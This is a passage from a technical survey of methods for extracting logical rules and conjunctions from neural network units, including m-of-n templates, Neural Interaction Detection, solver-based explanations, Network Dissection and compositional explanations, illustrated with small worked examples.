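A unit with ten inputs has 393,660 possible m-of-n rules. But for each m and n, the closest template always uses the n weights with the largest absolute values and copies their signs, so the method only has to check one template per pair. It can also skip templates whose bias has the opposite sign to the unit's. This leaves 30 templates for ten inputs and 110 for twenty. For each template, a formula gives the p that minimises the distance to the unit's weights and bias, and the nearest template gives the rule.

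This shortcut can select a template that is not the one that behaves most like the unit, as V shows. With inputs of −1 and +1, V's weights become 2, 1.5, 1 and −0.5, and its bias becomes −1.5. The nearest template is "at least three of x1, x2, x3 and NOT x4", with p = 1.3 and a squared distance of 1.30. The template for x1 AND x2 is second, at 1.42. The nearest template is wrong on two of the 16 patterns (it misses 1101 and wrongly includes 0110), while x1 AND x2 is wrong only on 1010.

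Alexander and Mozer also used templates for some nested rules, such as a count combined with other required conditions. V's exact formula is x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND NOT x4)), which has one more level of nesting than the rules they tested.

In their tests, the extracted rules often classified new examples as well as the networks did. In predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes, the rules were right 95.9% of the time and the networks 95.7%. In another task, the class consisted of inputs with exactly two of six properties. One hidden unit detected whether an input had at least two of the properties, another detected whether it had at least three, and the network put the input in the class only if the first unit was active and the second was not.

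The method did less well on recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. A single rule requiring at least five of 13 conditions reached 87.6%, compared with 94.2% for the network. Towell and Shavlik's more complicated rules had reached 93–96% on this task.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes a method that compares outputs instead of weights. The method splits a unit with uneven weights into a tree of two-input units, divides the bias between them, and tries every valid split. It scores each tree by e^(−error), where the error is the average absolute difference between the tree's outputs and the original unit's over a finite set of inputs, and keeps the tree with the highest score. A score of 1 means that the tree and the original unit agree on all of these inputs. This avoids the mismatch seen with V, but, as before, trying every split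 takes a lot of computation when a unit has many inputs.

### Neural Interaction Detection

The methods so far describe one unit at a time. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, instead ranked combinations of features by their importance across a whole network. Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, looks for sets of features with a non-additive joint effect on the output, meaning that the output cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature in the set. For example, x1 and x2 interact in x1·x2 but not in x1 + x2.

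The method works because features can interact only if some hidden unit depends on all of them. Suppose a network has one hidden layer, and every unit ignores at least one feature of a set. The output is a weighted sum of the units, so we can group the units by a feature they ignore. The output is then a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature, so the features do not interact as a set.

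The strength of a set of features at a first-layer unit is

strength = z × (smallest absolute weight from any feature in the set)

where z measures the unit's influence on the output. With one hidden layer, z is the absolute value of the unit's output weight. With more layers, it is a sum over all paths from the unit to the output, in which each path contributes the product of its absolute weights. Tsang and colleagues prove that z is an upper limit on how much the output can change for each unit of change in the activation.

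They considered six ways to combine the weights in a set: the maximum, the root mean square, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, and the minimum. They argued that a good measure should be zero if any feature has zero weight, should never fall when a weight grows, and should respond less to changes in large weights than in small ones. These requirements ruled out the first three. In tests on ten artificial functions, the minimum ranked the most true interactions ahead of the first false one. A mathematical result also supports the minimum. If the inputs range from −1 to 1, the best quadratic approximation to ReLU(a1·x1 + a2·x2) has an x1·x2 coefficient whose absolute value is between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller absolute weight.

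To avoid scoring every set, the method ranks each unit's features by absolute weight and considers only the top two, the top three, and so on up to all of them. With ten features, this gives nine sets per unit, out of 1,013 with two or more features. The method then sums each set's strength over the units that yield it and ranks the sets by total. To choose where to cut off the list, it adds the sets as interactions to a separate, simpler model, one by one from the highest-ranked, until that model's predictions stop improving.

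In the 2017 tests on the artificial functions, a variant that scored all pairs of features had, on average, a 0.92 chance of scoring a truly interacting pair above a non-interacting one. The chance was 0.87 for Additive Groves, a much slower method based on decision trees, and between 0.70 and 0.76 for three other statistical methods. With 1,000 features and 950 interacting pairs, the variant's figure was 0.984. In a network that predicted Californian house prices, longitude and latitude formed a strong pair, as one would expect.

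In these tests, the ranking often showed a single three-way interaction for x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3, which contains only pairwise interactions. Correlated features could also produce false interactions or hide real ones. The tests on artificial functions measured whether the method recovers interactions in the data, not what any one hidden unit encodes.

### What the interaction score misses

The strength formula omits the bias, so it can give the same score to units that compute different functions. P = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and U = ReLU(x1 + x2) both have weights of 1 and 1, so with equal output weights they get the same score for the pair x1 and x2. But on binary inputs P is an AND, while U's activation is x1 + x2, with no interaction. The mathematical argument for the minimum does not apply here because it assumes a bias of zero and inputs between −1 and 1. Over that range U's weighted sum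 is negative half the time, so the ReLU changes the output, but with inputs of 0 and 1 the sum is never negative and the ReLU has no effect. Measuring interaction effects on the activation itself avoids this problem.

A second limit comes from the greedy ranking, as V shows. For an assumed output weight of 1, the table compares the greedy ranking with the variant that scores all pairs.

| Pair | In a clause together? | Greedy ranking | All-pairs variant |
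|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | yes | 3 | 3 |
| x1, x3 | yes | not proposed | 2 |
| x2, x3 | no | not proposed | 2 |
| x1, x4 | yes | not proposed | 1 |
| x3, x4 | yes | not proposed | 1 |
| x2, x4 | no | not proposed | 1 |

The greedy ranking's candidates are x1 with x2, then the first three features, then all four. They don't include x1 with x3, or the features in V's second clause (x1, x3 and x4). In a larger network, the ranking could find x1 with x3 from another unit with large weights on both, but it would still be wrong about V.

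The all-pairs variant finds x1 with x3, but it gives the same score to x2 and x3, which share no clause. This score is correct by the method's own definition, because x2 and x3 interact. With x1 on and x4 off, V's activation is 0 with neither x2 nor x3, 1.5 with x2 alone, 0.5 with x3 alone and 3.5 with both. The two features affect how strongly V responds, but V fires with either one alone. The method also uses absolute weights, so it cannot show that x4 has to be off.

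Taking absolute values also causes a problem when units cancel each other. Tsang and colleagues note that ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) equals s for any weighted sum s. Each unit creates an interaction and gets a positive score, but their difference is linear. They consider exact cancellation very unlikely in a trained network, but partial cancellation does occur, as in the networks of Adler and colleagues, where units with negative output weights corrected the errors of the others.

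### Matching the weights of paired features

Adler and colleagues trained networks on ORs of two-feature clauses that shared no inputs, and used a much simpler method to recover the rule. The first-layer weight matrix has one row per unit and one column per feature, so each column contains the units' weights on that feature. The method takes the absolute values of the weights, computes the correlation between every two columns, and matches each feature with the one whose column correlates most strongly with its own. In the four-input classifier, whose hidden units are P and Q, the columns for x1 and x2 are both (1, 0) and those for x3 and x4 are both (0, 1), so the method finds the right pairs.

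Taking absolute values lets the method also use units with negative output weights, whose weights on a clause's two features tend to have opposite signs.

Adler and colleagues tested the method with different numbers of hidden units, clauses and training examples, using ten random formulas for each setting. The method almost always recovered the entire formula when the network had seen enough examples to make few errors on new inputs, but it can't recover a formula the network hasn't learned.

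Matching columns gives the clauses of a rule learned by a whole layer rather than one unit, so it still works when each clause is spread over several units that also serve other clauses. But it assumes that every clause has exactly two features and that no feature is in two clauses, so it does not work for a rule like V's, which has x1 in both clauses and three features in one of them. The method also returns a partner for every feature, even one that has none, so it is a useful warning when matches disagree, such as when x1 is closest to x2 but x2 is closest to x5. Because the method ignores biases and signs, it does not show whether the network joins two features by AND or by OR.

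### Continuous inputs

For a first-layer unit with binary inputs, the minimal-set search is the best choice because it accounts for the bias and the signs of all the weights, and every clause it returns is correct. If the list of clauses is too long to read, an m-of-n rule can summarise it, and one can check that rule against the unit on a sample of inputs.

Marques-Silva and colleagues extend the search to continuous inputs with known upper and lower limits. A condition now fixes a feature at its value in a particular input, and its contribution is how much this value raises the sum compared with the feature's least favourable value. If P's inputs lie between 0 and 1, its lowest sum is −1, so the conditions have to contribute more than 1 in total. For the input x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.8, the contributions are 0.9 and 0.8, so both conditions are needed. If x1 could go up to 1.5 and had that value,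 x1 alone would be enough. The clauses therefore depend on the features' ranges, and the search has to be repeated for each input of interest.

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) applies a similar search to image classifiers. It describes an image by the strengths of a set of concepts, each between 0 and 1, and starts from all the concepts in one image. It removes a concept if the predicted class would still beat every other class in the worst case. Finding the smallest set is harder than with two classes, because a concept that helps against one rival class may not help against another. Mixed-integer linear programming, a general optimisation method, can find it exactly. The resulting set explains the classifier's decision but does not describe a hidden unit.

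Another option is to turn continuous features into binary ones before training. For a breast cancer task, Alexander and Mozer coded each measurement as several yes-or-no inputs, one for each threshold. The resulting rules hold for all inputs and use conditions such as "thickness above 3", but someone has to choose the thresholds.

Neural Interaction Detection suits continuous inputs better than binary ones, since most of its tests used continuous inputs. It quickly lists candidates when there are too many features to search. The features should be on a common scale, because measuring a length in metres instead of millimetres makes the weight a thousand times larger without changing what the network does.

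### Deeper layers and logic solvers

The weights of a unit in the second hidden layer apply to the activations of other units, not to input features. A minimal set for such a unit might be "unit 3 is active and unit 7 is silent", and each condition has its own formula over the inputs. The search for continuous inputs also requires a fixed upper limit on each input, which ReLU activations lack. Adler and colleagues propose splitting each deeper weight matrix into a part that decodes the previous layer's features and a part that encodes the features for the next layer. They describe their first attempts as preliminary, and these covered only networks with one hidden layer, some with an embedding layer before it and others with several outputs.

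Even checking a proposed rule is hard for a network with several layers. For a single first-layer unit with binary inputs, computing one worst-case sum is enough to tell whether a clause guarantees firing. For a whole ReLU network, Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that the problem is co-NP-complete, even for simple rules that restrict each input to a range. Checking m-of-n rules falls into the same complexity class. No known algorithm solves every case of these problems in time polynomial in the network's size.

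Some researchers therefore use logic solvers, programs that decide whether a formula can be true. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, look for conditions that guarantee the predicted class. They start from one input, write the whole network as a formula, and use the solver to prove that this input cannot lead to any other class. A technique called Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a more general condition on the inputs that still rules out the other classes. The condition can relate several features, as in "x1 + x2 is greater than 1.5", whereas many earlier methods gave only a separate range for each feature.

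The ReLU units account for most of the computation. Each can be active or silent, so 50 units give up to 2^50 cases. Kolárik and colleagues reduce this number by using each unit's state on the chosen input. They either guide the solver to try that state first, while still allowing the other, or fix the unit in that state and add this restriction to the explanation. They prove that the restricted explanation is valid for the original network, because it covers only inputs that put the fixed units in those states.

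On the input 1100, the four-input classifier has P active and Q inactive. With both units fixed in these states, the output is 2(x1 + x2 − 1) − 1, which is positive when x1 + x2 > 1.5. Keeping Q inactive also requires x3 + x4 ≤ 1. On binary inputs, these conditions give the explanation x1 AND x2 AND NOT (x3 AND x4), which is correct but leaves out 1111, which is also in class 1. If Q is not fixed, x1 + x2 > 1.5 is enough for class 1, since Q can only raise the output.

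A hybrid version is meant to fix only the units that matter least. It makes a small change to the input that alters the predicted class. Any units that switch on or off as a result stay free, and the solver fixes the rest.

Kolárik and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets and two medical ones, using 100 inputs from each. The networks had 50 units in each hidden layer, and those for images had up to 14 layers. Each explanation had a time limit of between 5 and 15 minutes. Without fixing or guidance, the solver never finished on heart attack risk networks with more than four layers. Fixing all units was fastest on the medical data and on traffic signs, but it ran out of time on deeper networks for the other two image datasets. The hybrid version was usually the best or second best.

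In the four-input example, fixing Q made the explanation narrower. But in the heart attack networks with one to four layers, the explanation from fixing all units always contained the one from the guided version, so fixing units lost no generality compared with guidance. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the simpler formulas make it easier for interpolation to generalise.

Some of the explanations took up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX, an earlier tool that gives a range for each feature. People can explore a formula this large with further software, for instance to find how much each pixel of a digit can darken without changing the class, but they cannot read it as a list of clauses.

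These explanations also concern the predicted class, not a hidden unit. The same reasoning would work for a unit in any layer if the solver had to rule out "this unit is silent" instead of "the network predicts another class". Kolárik and colleagues did not test this, and it would probably require a similar amount of computation. For deeper units in large models, it is often more practical to fit a formula to recorded activations, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) does for a network trained on the board game Othello. Such a formula describes how the unit behaved on the recorded inputs and is not guaranteed to hold for others.

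## Finding a unit's conjunctions from its activations on labelled data

Fitting a formula to a unit's recorded activations works for units in any layer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set of inputs, called the probing dataset, with labels for the concepts in each one. A concept is a feature with a name, such as "water" or "blue".
2. Choose a threshold, and count the unit as firing when its activation is above it.
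3. Search for the formula over the concepts that best matches where the unit fires.
4. Score the match, usually by intersection over union (IoU).

IoU is the number of inputs where the unit fires and the formula holds, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when there is no overlap.

### One concept per unit

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) applied this procedure to image classifiers, using single concepts as the formulas. Its probing dataset, Broden, has labels for about 1,200 colours, textures, materials, objects, object parts and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels, which matters because the units in these classifiers are convolutional. Each unit computes its weighted sum at many positions in the image and produces a map of activations instead of one number.

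For each unit, Bau and colleagues chose the threshold that the activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the image and compared the positions above the threshold with the pixels labelled with each concept. The concept with the highest intersection over union (IoU) became the unit's label, and the unit counted as a detector if this IoU was above 0.04.

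*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this cutoff as surprisingly low and unexplained. Scores are low partly because a unit can fire at far fewer positions than a concept covers. If a unit fires at 0.5% of positions and a concept covers 5%, their IoU is at most 0.1, even if the unit never fires outside the concept. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports their comparisons between networks, but it is little evidence of whether any one unit's label is right.

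They also asked people whether each label described the image regions that activated a unit most. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, people accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

In another experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of that last layer with random mixtures of them by rotating the layer's activations. The rotation kept all the information a classifier could use, but the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. The labels therefore reflect something about the individual units, and a layer can discriminate between classes equally well whether or not its units match named concepts.

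### From concepts to formulas

A single concept cannot express a conjunction. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore searched for formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They used 1,105 concepts for images, which gives about 12 billion formulas of three concepts if each new concept can be joined by AND, OR or AND NOT. Scoring all of them would take far too long, so they used beam search. It scores every single concept and keeps the ten best, then extends each of these by one concept in every possible way and keeps the ten best results. It repeats the extension step until the formulas reach a maximum number of concepts.

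Unit R from the four-input example shows what the scores mean. R fires on the five patterns with at least three inputs on.

| Formula | Patterns where it holds | Shared with R | In either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 0.44 |
| x1 AND x2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| (x1 OR x2) AND x3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| ((x1 AND x2) OR x3) AND x4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) | 7 | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |
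| at least three of the four | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |

Network Dissection would label R with x1 or any other input, since all four tie. With two concepts, the best formula is x1 AND x2, again tied with the other pairs. The class rule scores higher still, at 0.71, but a high score does not prove that a unit computes the formula it matches. R computes neither the class rule nor x1 AND x2. Both are true for 1100, where R does not fire, and R fires on 1011, where x1 AND x2 is false.

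Beam search could not have found the class rule anyway, because it adds one concept at a time. In a formula built this way, the last concept can determine the result alone, as when a formula ending in "AND x4" is false whenever x4 is off. No single input can do this in the class rule or in R's exact formula. The best formula built one concept at a time for R scores 0.67, whatever the length limit.

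### What the formulas showed in trained classifiers

Mu and Andreas first studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to recognise 365 types of scene. The average IoU was 0.059 with one concept and 0.099 with up to ten. One unit's single-concept label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula had an IoU of 0.17 and included pitches, courts and baseball fields, so the unit seems to detect sports grounds more generally, although the formula excluded football fields.

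They then inspected the formulas of 128 units by hand and judged 31% of the units to be polysemantic. Of the other 88 units, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as kinds of tower. Another 28 seemed to detect something that the dataset had no word for. For instance, one formula joined cradles, buses and fire escapes, which all have vertical rails. Only ten units had formulas of the form "A AND NOT B", such as water or rivers that are not blue.

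Most of the formulas were ORs, but image units may detect conjunctions that the formulas miss. Because the labels are on pixels, "A AND B" holds only where both labels cover the same pixel, as "car" and "red" can. A unit that responds to windows above wheels, like the car detector in InceptionV1, would not match "window AND wheel", because windows and wheels do not share pixels. Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" for later work.

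Conjunctions were easier to see in a language classifier. It took two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicted whether the premise implied the hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. Mu and Andreas examined the 1,024 units in its last hidden layer on 10,000 sentence pairs, and counted a unit as firing when its activation was above zero. The concepts were common words and parts of speech in either sentence, and how many words the sentences shared.

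One unit's formula included the conjunction of "man" in the premise and no "man" in the hypothesis, and the unit's output weights favoured "contradiction". Another unit, which also favoured "contradiction", fired mainly when the hypothesis contained "nobody". Both units encode shortcuts in the training data rather than what makes one sentence contradict another.

A closer match between a unit and its rule did not always go with better performance. In the image classifier, predictions tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated units with a high IoU (a correlation of 0.31), but in the language classifier they tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.60). Mu and Andreas argue that rules about single words are too simple for the language task, so a unit that fits one well is probably relying on a shortcut.

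### High scores without much information

IoU depends on how often a unit fires. Hidden unit U, which computes x1 OR x2, fires on 12 of the 16 patterns, so a formula that is always true has an IoU of 0.75 with it. That is higher than the score of the class rule for R, but it reflects only how often U fires.

The same thing can happen in trained networks. One unit in the language classifier had an IoU of 0.586 with a formula that required a noun in the premise and excluded three words from the hypothesis. Most sentences contain a noun, and Mu and Andreas called the unit's function unclear. The formula for the "man" unit had an IoU of only 0.123 but was much more informative. It therefore helps to compare a formula's IoU with the share of inputs on which the unit fires, which is the IoU of an always-true formula.

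### How the threshold changes the formula

If only activations above 1 count as firing, U fires on just the four patterns with both x1 and x2 on. The formula that matches U then changes from an OR to x1 AND x2, which has an IoU of 1, as it does for P. Network Dissection and Mu and Andreas's image experiments used only the top 0.5% of activations, so a conjunction found there may describe only a unit's strongest responses.

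La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, addressed this by finding a separate formula for each of several activation ranges. They used k-means clustering to divide a unit's nonzero activations into five ranges. For U, two ranges would be enough, because an activation of 1 means that exactly one of x1 and x2 is on, and an activation of 2 means that both are. The separate formulas would show that U doesn't need both inputs to activate.

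Five searches per unit would have been slow, so La Rosa and colleagues first computed an upper limit on each formula's IoU and skipped formulas that could not have the highest IoU. This cut the average number of exact calculations per unit from about 40,000 to 129, and the time from over an hour to less than two minutes.

In ResNet-18, the formulas for the lowest range had the highest average IoU, at 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest range. But 93% of the formulas for the lowest range were generic, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of formula from untrained networks, so running the search on an untrained copy of a network is a good way to identify formulas that don't reflect anything the network learned.

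At higher activations, the formulas usually became more specific. One unit responded to streets in increasingly narrow contexts as its activation rose. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as polysemantic if its formulas for the five ranges were not all related, and about 85% of the 128 units they inspected met this criterion. Mu and Andreas, who considered only the strongest activations, reported 31%. Both figures depend on personal judgements about which concepts are related.

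### How often beam search misses the best formula

Beam search can discard the beginning of the best formula. Suppose it keeps only the five best candidates for R and stops at three concepts. At two concepts, pairs joined by AND score 0.50 and fill the beam, so the search drops x1 OR x2, which scores 0.42. Adding a third concept to an AND pair never raises the score above 0.50, and the search never reaches (x1 OR x2) AND x3, which scores 0.57.

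In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) developed a search that always finds the best formula up to a given length. For each partial formula, it calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that could result from adding more concepts. It can calculate these limits because OR can only add positions where the formula holds, while AND and AND NOT can only remove them. The search drops a partial formula when its upper limit is below the lower limit of another.

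On Broden, where many labels overlap, this took about 96 minutes per unit, about as long as ordinary beam search. Checking every formula would have taken roughly 400 million hours. La Rosa and Gilpin compared the results of the two searches for three image classifiers, with formulas of up to three concepts. The IoU columns cover only the units for which the searches gave different formulas.

| Classifier | Units where beam search missed the best formula | Average IoU, beam search | Average IoU, best formula |
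|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The differences in score are very small, and some of the "missed" formulas had the same IoU as the best one. But the meaning often changed, because most of the differing pairs did not contain the same concepts. These cases often involved AND or AND NOT, so beam search is least reliable for conjunctions.

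One example was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". It suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, which the dataset cannot support because it contains none. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same score and excludes only flowers in dining rooms, a combination that does occur in the dataset.

The guarantee applies only to formulas that add one new concept at a time, so the search still cannot find R's exact formula or the class rule. It also does not correct for missing concepts or an unsuitable dataset.

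### How the concept list and the dataset change the formula

If x2 is missing from the concept list, the best label for P is x1, with an IoU of 0.50. The label no longer shows the conjunction, and nothing in the result indicates that a concept is missing.

Human labels for every pixel are expensive, so few datasets have them and each covers a fixed list of concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaced the human labels with those of an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can mark the pixels of any concept a user names. The user can look at the images that produced a poor match, add a concept such as "shop window", and run the search again.

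They compared the two kinds of label on the same images and concepts, for a ResNet18 scene classifier. For the highest of five activation ranges, the average IoU was similar, at 0.079 with the model's labels and 0.070 with human ones, but the two sets of formulas shared only 56% of their concepts. In the three lowest ranges, they shared 82–91%. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what was probably the same object. Others were errors, such as storage tanks that the model labelled as arcade machines.

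The new method was most useful for a classifier of bird species, because the bird photographs had no suitable human labels. When La Rosa and Gilpin tested this classifier on ADE20k, a labelled dataset of everyday scenes, one of its units matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328. This is an excellent score by the usual standards, but pool tables have nothing to do with bird species. In a study with 100 participants, formulas based on the scenes scored 1.51 out of 5 for relevance to the bird task, while formulas based on the model's labels for bird photographs scored 4.30.

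Even two ordinary datasets can lead to different labels for the same unit. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection on 123 units of a scene classifier, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. The two labels were very different for 60 of the units. One unit was labelled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k (IoU 0.069) and a "horse" detector with Pascal (IoU 0.171). The label from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other, so polysemantic units probably don't explain most of these differences. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probing dataset that resembles the training data.

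They also found that many commonly used concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. For example, concepts used to explain "bathroom", such as "toilet" and "shower", were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This casts doubt on whether the classifier recognises the class by first recognising those concepts.

### Checking a formula on held-out data

A search through billions of formulas will find some that fit the data by chance. Suppose the probing dataset has every pattern except 0111, 1011 and 1100. In this dataset, R fires only on 1101, 1110 and 1111, and x1 AND x2 holds on exactly the same patterns, so the IoU is 1. The IoU is 0 on the three missing patterns and 0.50 on all 16. The reported score should therefore come from inputs that the search did not use. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) also recommend this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

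Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how much data is needed. Let n be the number of inputs on which the unit fires or the formula holds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured IoU of one formula is within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of its true value. If the search chooses among k formulas, replacing δ with δ/k makes the limit hold for all of them at once. For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, n has to be about 740 for one formula chosen in advance and about 5,400 for a search over 12 billion. The size of the search therefore matters less than one might expect. But a margin of 0.005 needs 100 times as many inputs, and the average gaps between beam search and the optimal search were even smaller than that. The calculation also assumes independent inputs, which neighbouring pixels are not.

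Yan and colleagues also propose testing a label's stability by drawing many new datasets of the same size from the original, with replacement, then repeating the search on each and counting how often it returns each label. For R, a search limited to two concepts would return different pairs on different draws, because all six pairs are equally good. This variation would suggest that no single pair describes the unit. But the test can't reveal problems that affect the whole dataset, such as a missing concept, so a stable label could still change completely with another dataset.

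### Which scores can detect a wrong formula

IoU is one of many scores. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) adds another, the share of the formula's area in which the unit fires. In the four-input example, this score is 1 for x1 AND x2 AND x3, because P fires whenever that formula holds, even though P does not need x3. The opposite measure, the share of the unit's firings on which the formula holds, is 1 for x1 alone, because x1 is on whenever P fires. IoU is 0.50 for both wrong formulas and 1 for the right one.

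Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests and applied them to 18 scores, using units from image and language models. The first test deleted half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too specific. The second added as many random labels as there were real ones, which makes it too general. A reliable score should fall in both tests. IoU fell for 94% of units in the first test and for almost all units in the second. The share of the concept's examples on which the unit fires fell for only 46% of units in the first test, and the share of the unit's firings that contain the concept never fell in the second.

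People also estimate that last measure when they look only at the images that activate a unit most, as in Bau and colleagues' study. Overly general labels can easily pass this check.

Only five scores passed both tests, including IoU and the ordinary correlation between the labels and the unit's activation. Correlation was better than IoU at identifying the correct concept for units with a known function, probably because it uses the strength of the activation and needs no threshold. It is a useful second check on a formula found by maximising IoU.

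### Checking a formula on generated inputs

Another way to test a description is to create new inputs that fit it. In *CoSy* (2024), Kopf, Bommer and colleagues used a text-to-image model to generate images from a unit's description, then compared the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary images. One score is the AUC, the chance that a random generated image activates the unit more than a random ordinary one. A value of 0.5 means the description is no better than chance. The other score is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation for the ordinary images.

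Kopf and colleagues checked the method by applying it to output units, whose correct descriptions are the names of their classes. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for the correct names and between 0.44 and 0.49 for random ones. They then compared three methods for describing hidden units near the output of six networks. Two mostly scored well, with averages between 0.73 and 0.96, but the third, MILAN, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65. MILAN's descriptions were often vague, such as "white areas", and they note that an image generator may not draw these reliably. Only one of the three methods can produce formulas, and they limited it to single concepts, so the comparison did not test any conjunctions.

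A more basic weakness is that the method can't distinguish a unit that needs both features of a conjunction from one that needs only one of them. Suppose the description of U is "x1 AND x2". Every input generated from it gives U an activation of 2, and every input without the pair gives 0 or 1, so the AUC is a perfect 1. P gets the same score for the same description, even though U needs only one of the two features. Oikarinen and colleagues point out more generally that inputs generated from a description can't show what else activates the unit, so such tests favour descriptions that are too specific.

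The solution is to include inputs that satisfy only part of the conjunction. The patterns 1000 and 0100 activate U but not P, so they distinguish the two. With images or text, one can edit an existing input to add or remove one feature at a time. Mu and Andreas made similar edits to test whether their formulas predict the classifier's behaviour. The unit for water that is not blue contributed to the class "swimming hole", and when they coloured the water blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". In the language classifier, they changed the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", and the prediction changed from "implied" to "contradiction".

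These edits changed the predictions in the expected direction, but an edit can affect many units at once, so showing that the classifier depends on a particular unit requires ablating that unit. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as causal proof that a model encodes a concept.

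## Measuring joint effects by masking inputs

Removing one feature from an input shows whether a unit responds to that feature, but not whether the response depends on the other features present. We can test for this dependence by comparing the unit's activation across every combination of kept and removed features in a set. The interaction effect summarizes this comparison as one number per set.

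### The alternating sum

To mask a feature is to replace its value with a fixed baseline value, such as 0. Let v(T) be the network's output when the features in the set T keep their values and the baseline replaces all the others. For a pair of features, the interaction effect is

I(x1, x2) = v(x1, x2) − v(x1) − v(x2) + v(∅)

where v(∅) is the output with everything masked. This equals the effect of adding x1 when x2 is present, minus the effect of adding x1 when x2 is masked. It is zero if the contributions of the two features simply add up.

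For a set S of any size, with |S| members, the effect is

I(S) = sum of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T), over all subsets T of S

so v(T) gets a plus sign if T leaves out an even number of the members of S, and a minus sign if it leaves out an odd number. Game theorists call this the Harsanyi dividend and use it to measure what a group of players achieves beyond its smaller groups. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, used it to explain the outputs of neural networks.

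The effects of all sets of features, including the empty set, add up to the output on the unmasked input. In this sum, each v(T) appears once for every set that contains T, with a plus sign if the set adds an even number of features to T and a minus sign if it adds an odd number. There are equally many plus and minus signs unless T contains every feature, so everything cancels except the output on the unmasked input. The same argument works for masked inputs, so the effects reproduce the network's output on all 2^n masked versions of an input with n features.

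The formula works for any number the network computes from its input, including the activation of a single hidden unit in any layer. If an output is a weighted sum of activations, the inputs' effects on that output are the same weighted sum of their effects on the activations.

The effects add up for any function, so the fact that they add up is not evidence that a network computes with these combinations. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, raise this problem themselves and look for other evidence, such as most effects being close to zero and the same effects recurring across inputs.

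### Three units with all inputs on

The table gives the nonzero effects for the pattern 1111 in the four-input example, with a baseline of 0.

| Quantity | Nonzero effects | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| P | {x1, x2}: +1 | 1 |
| U | {x1}: +1, {x2}: +1 | 2 |
| R | each of the four triples: +1, all four inputs: −2 | 2 |
| Output 2P + 2Q − 1 | ∅: −1, {x1, x2}: +2, {x3, x4}: +2 | 3 |

The joint effect of x1 and x2 is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for P and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for U. U is most active when both inputs are on, but each input adds 1 whether or not the other is on. Neural Interaction Detection, which ignores the bias, gave P and U the same score for this pair.

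R's activation is 0 when two or fewer inputs are on, so single inputs and pairs have no effect. With three inputs on, its activation is 1, so each triple has an effect of +1. With all four on, the effects of the four triples add up to 4, but the activation is only 2, so the full set has an effect of −2.

This −2 only corrects for overlap, because all four triples are present at once in 1111. It isn't evidence against anything, since adding the fourth input raises R's activation from 1 to 2. The Shapley value, a common measure of the importance of single features, divides each effect equally among the members of its set. Each input to R therefore gets a third of the effect of each of the three triples that contain it, plus a quarter of −2, for a total of +0.5.

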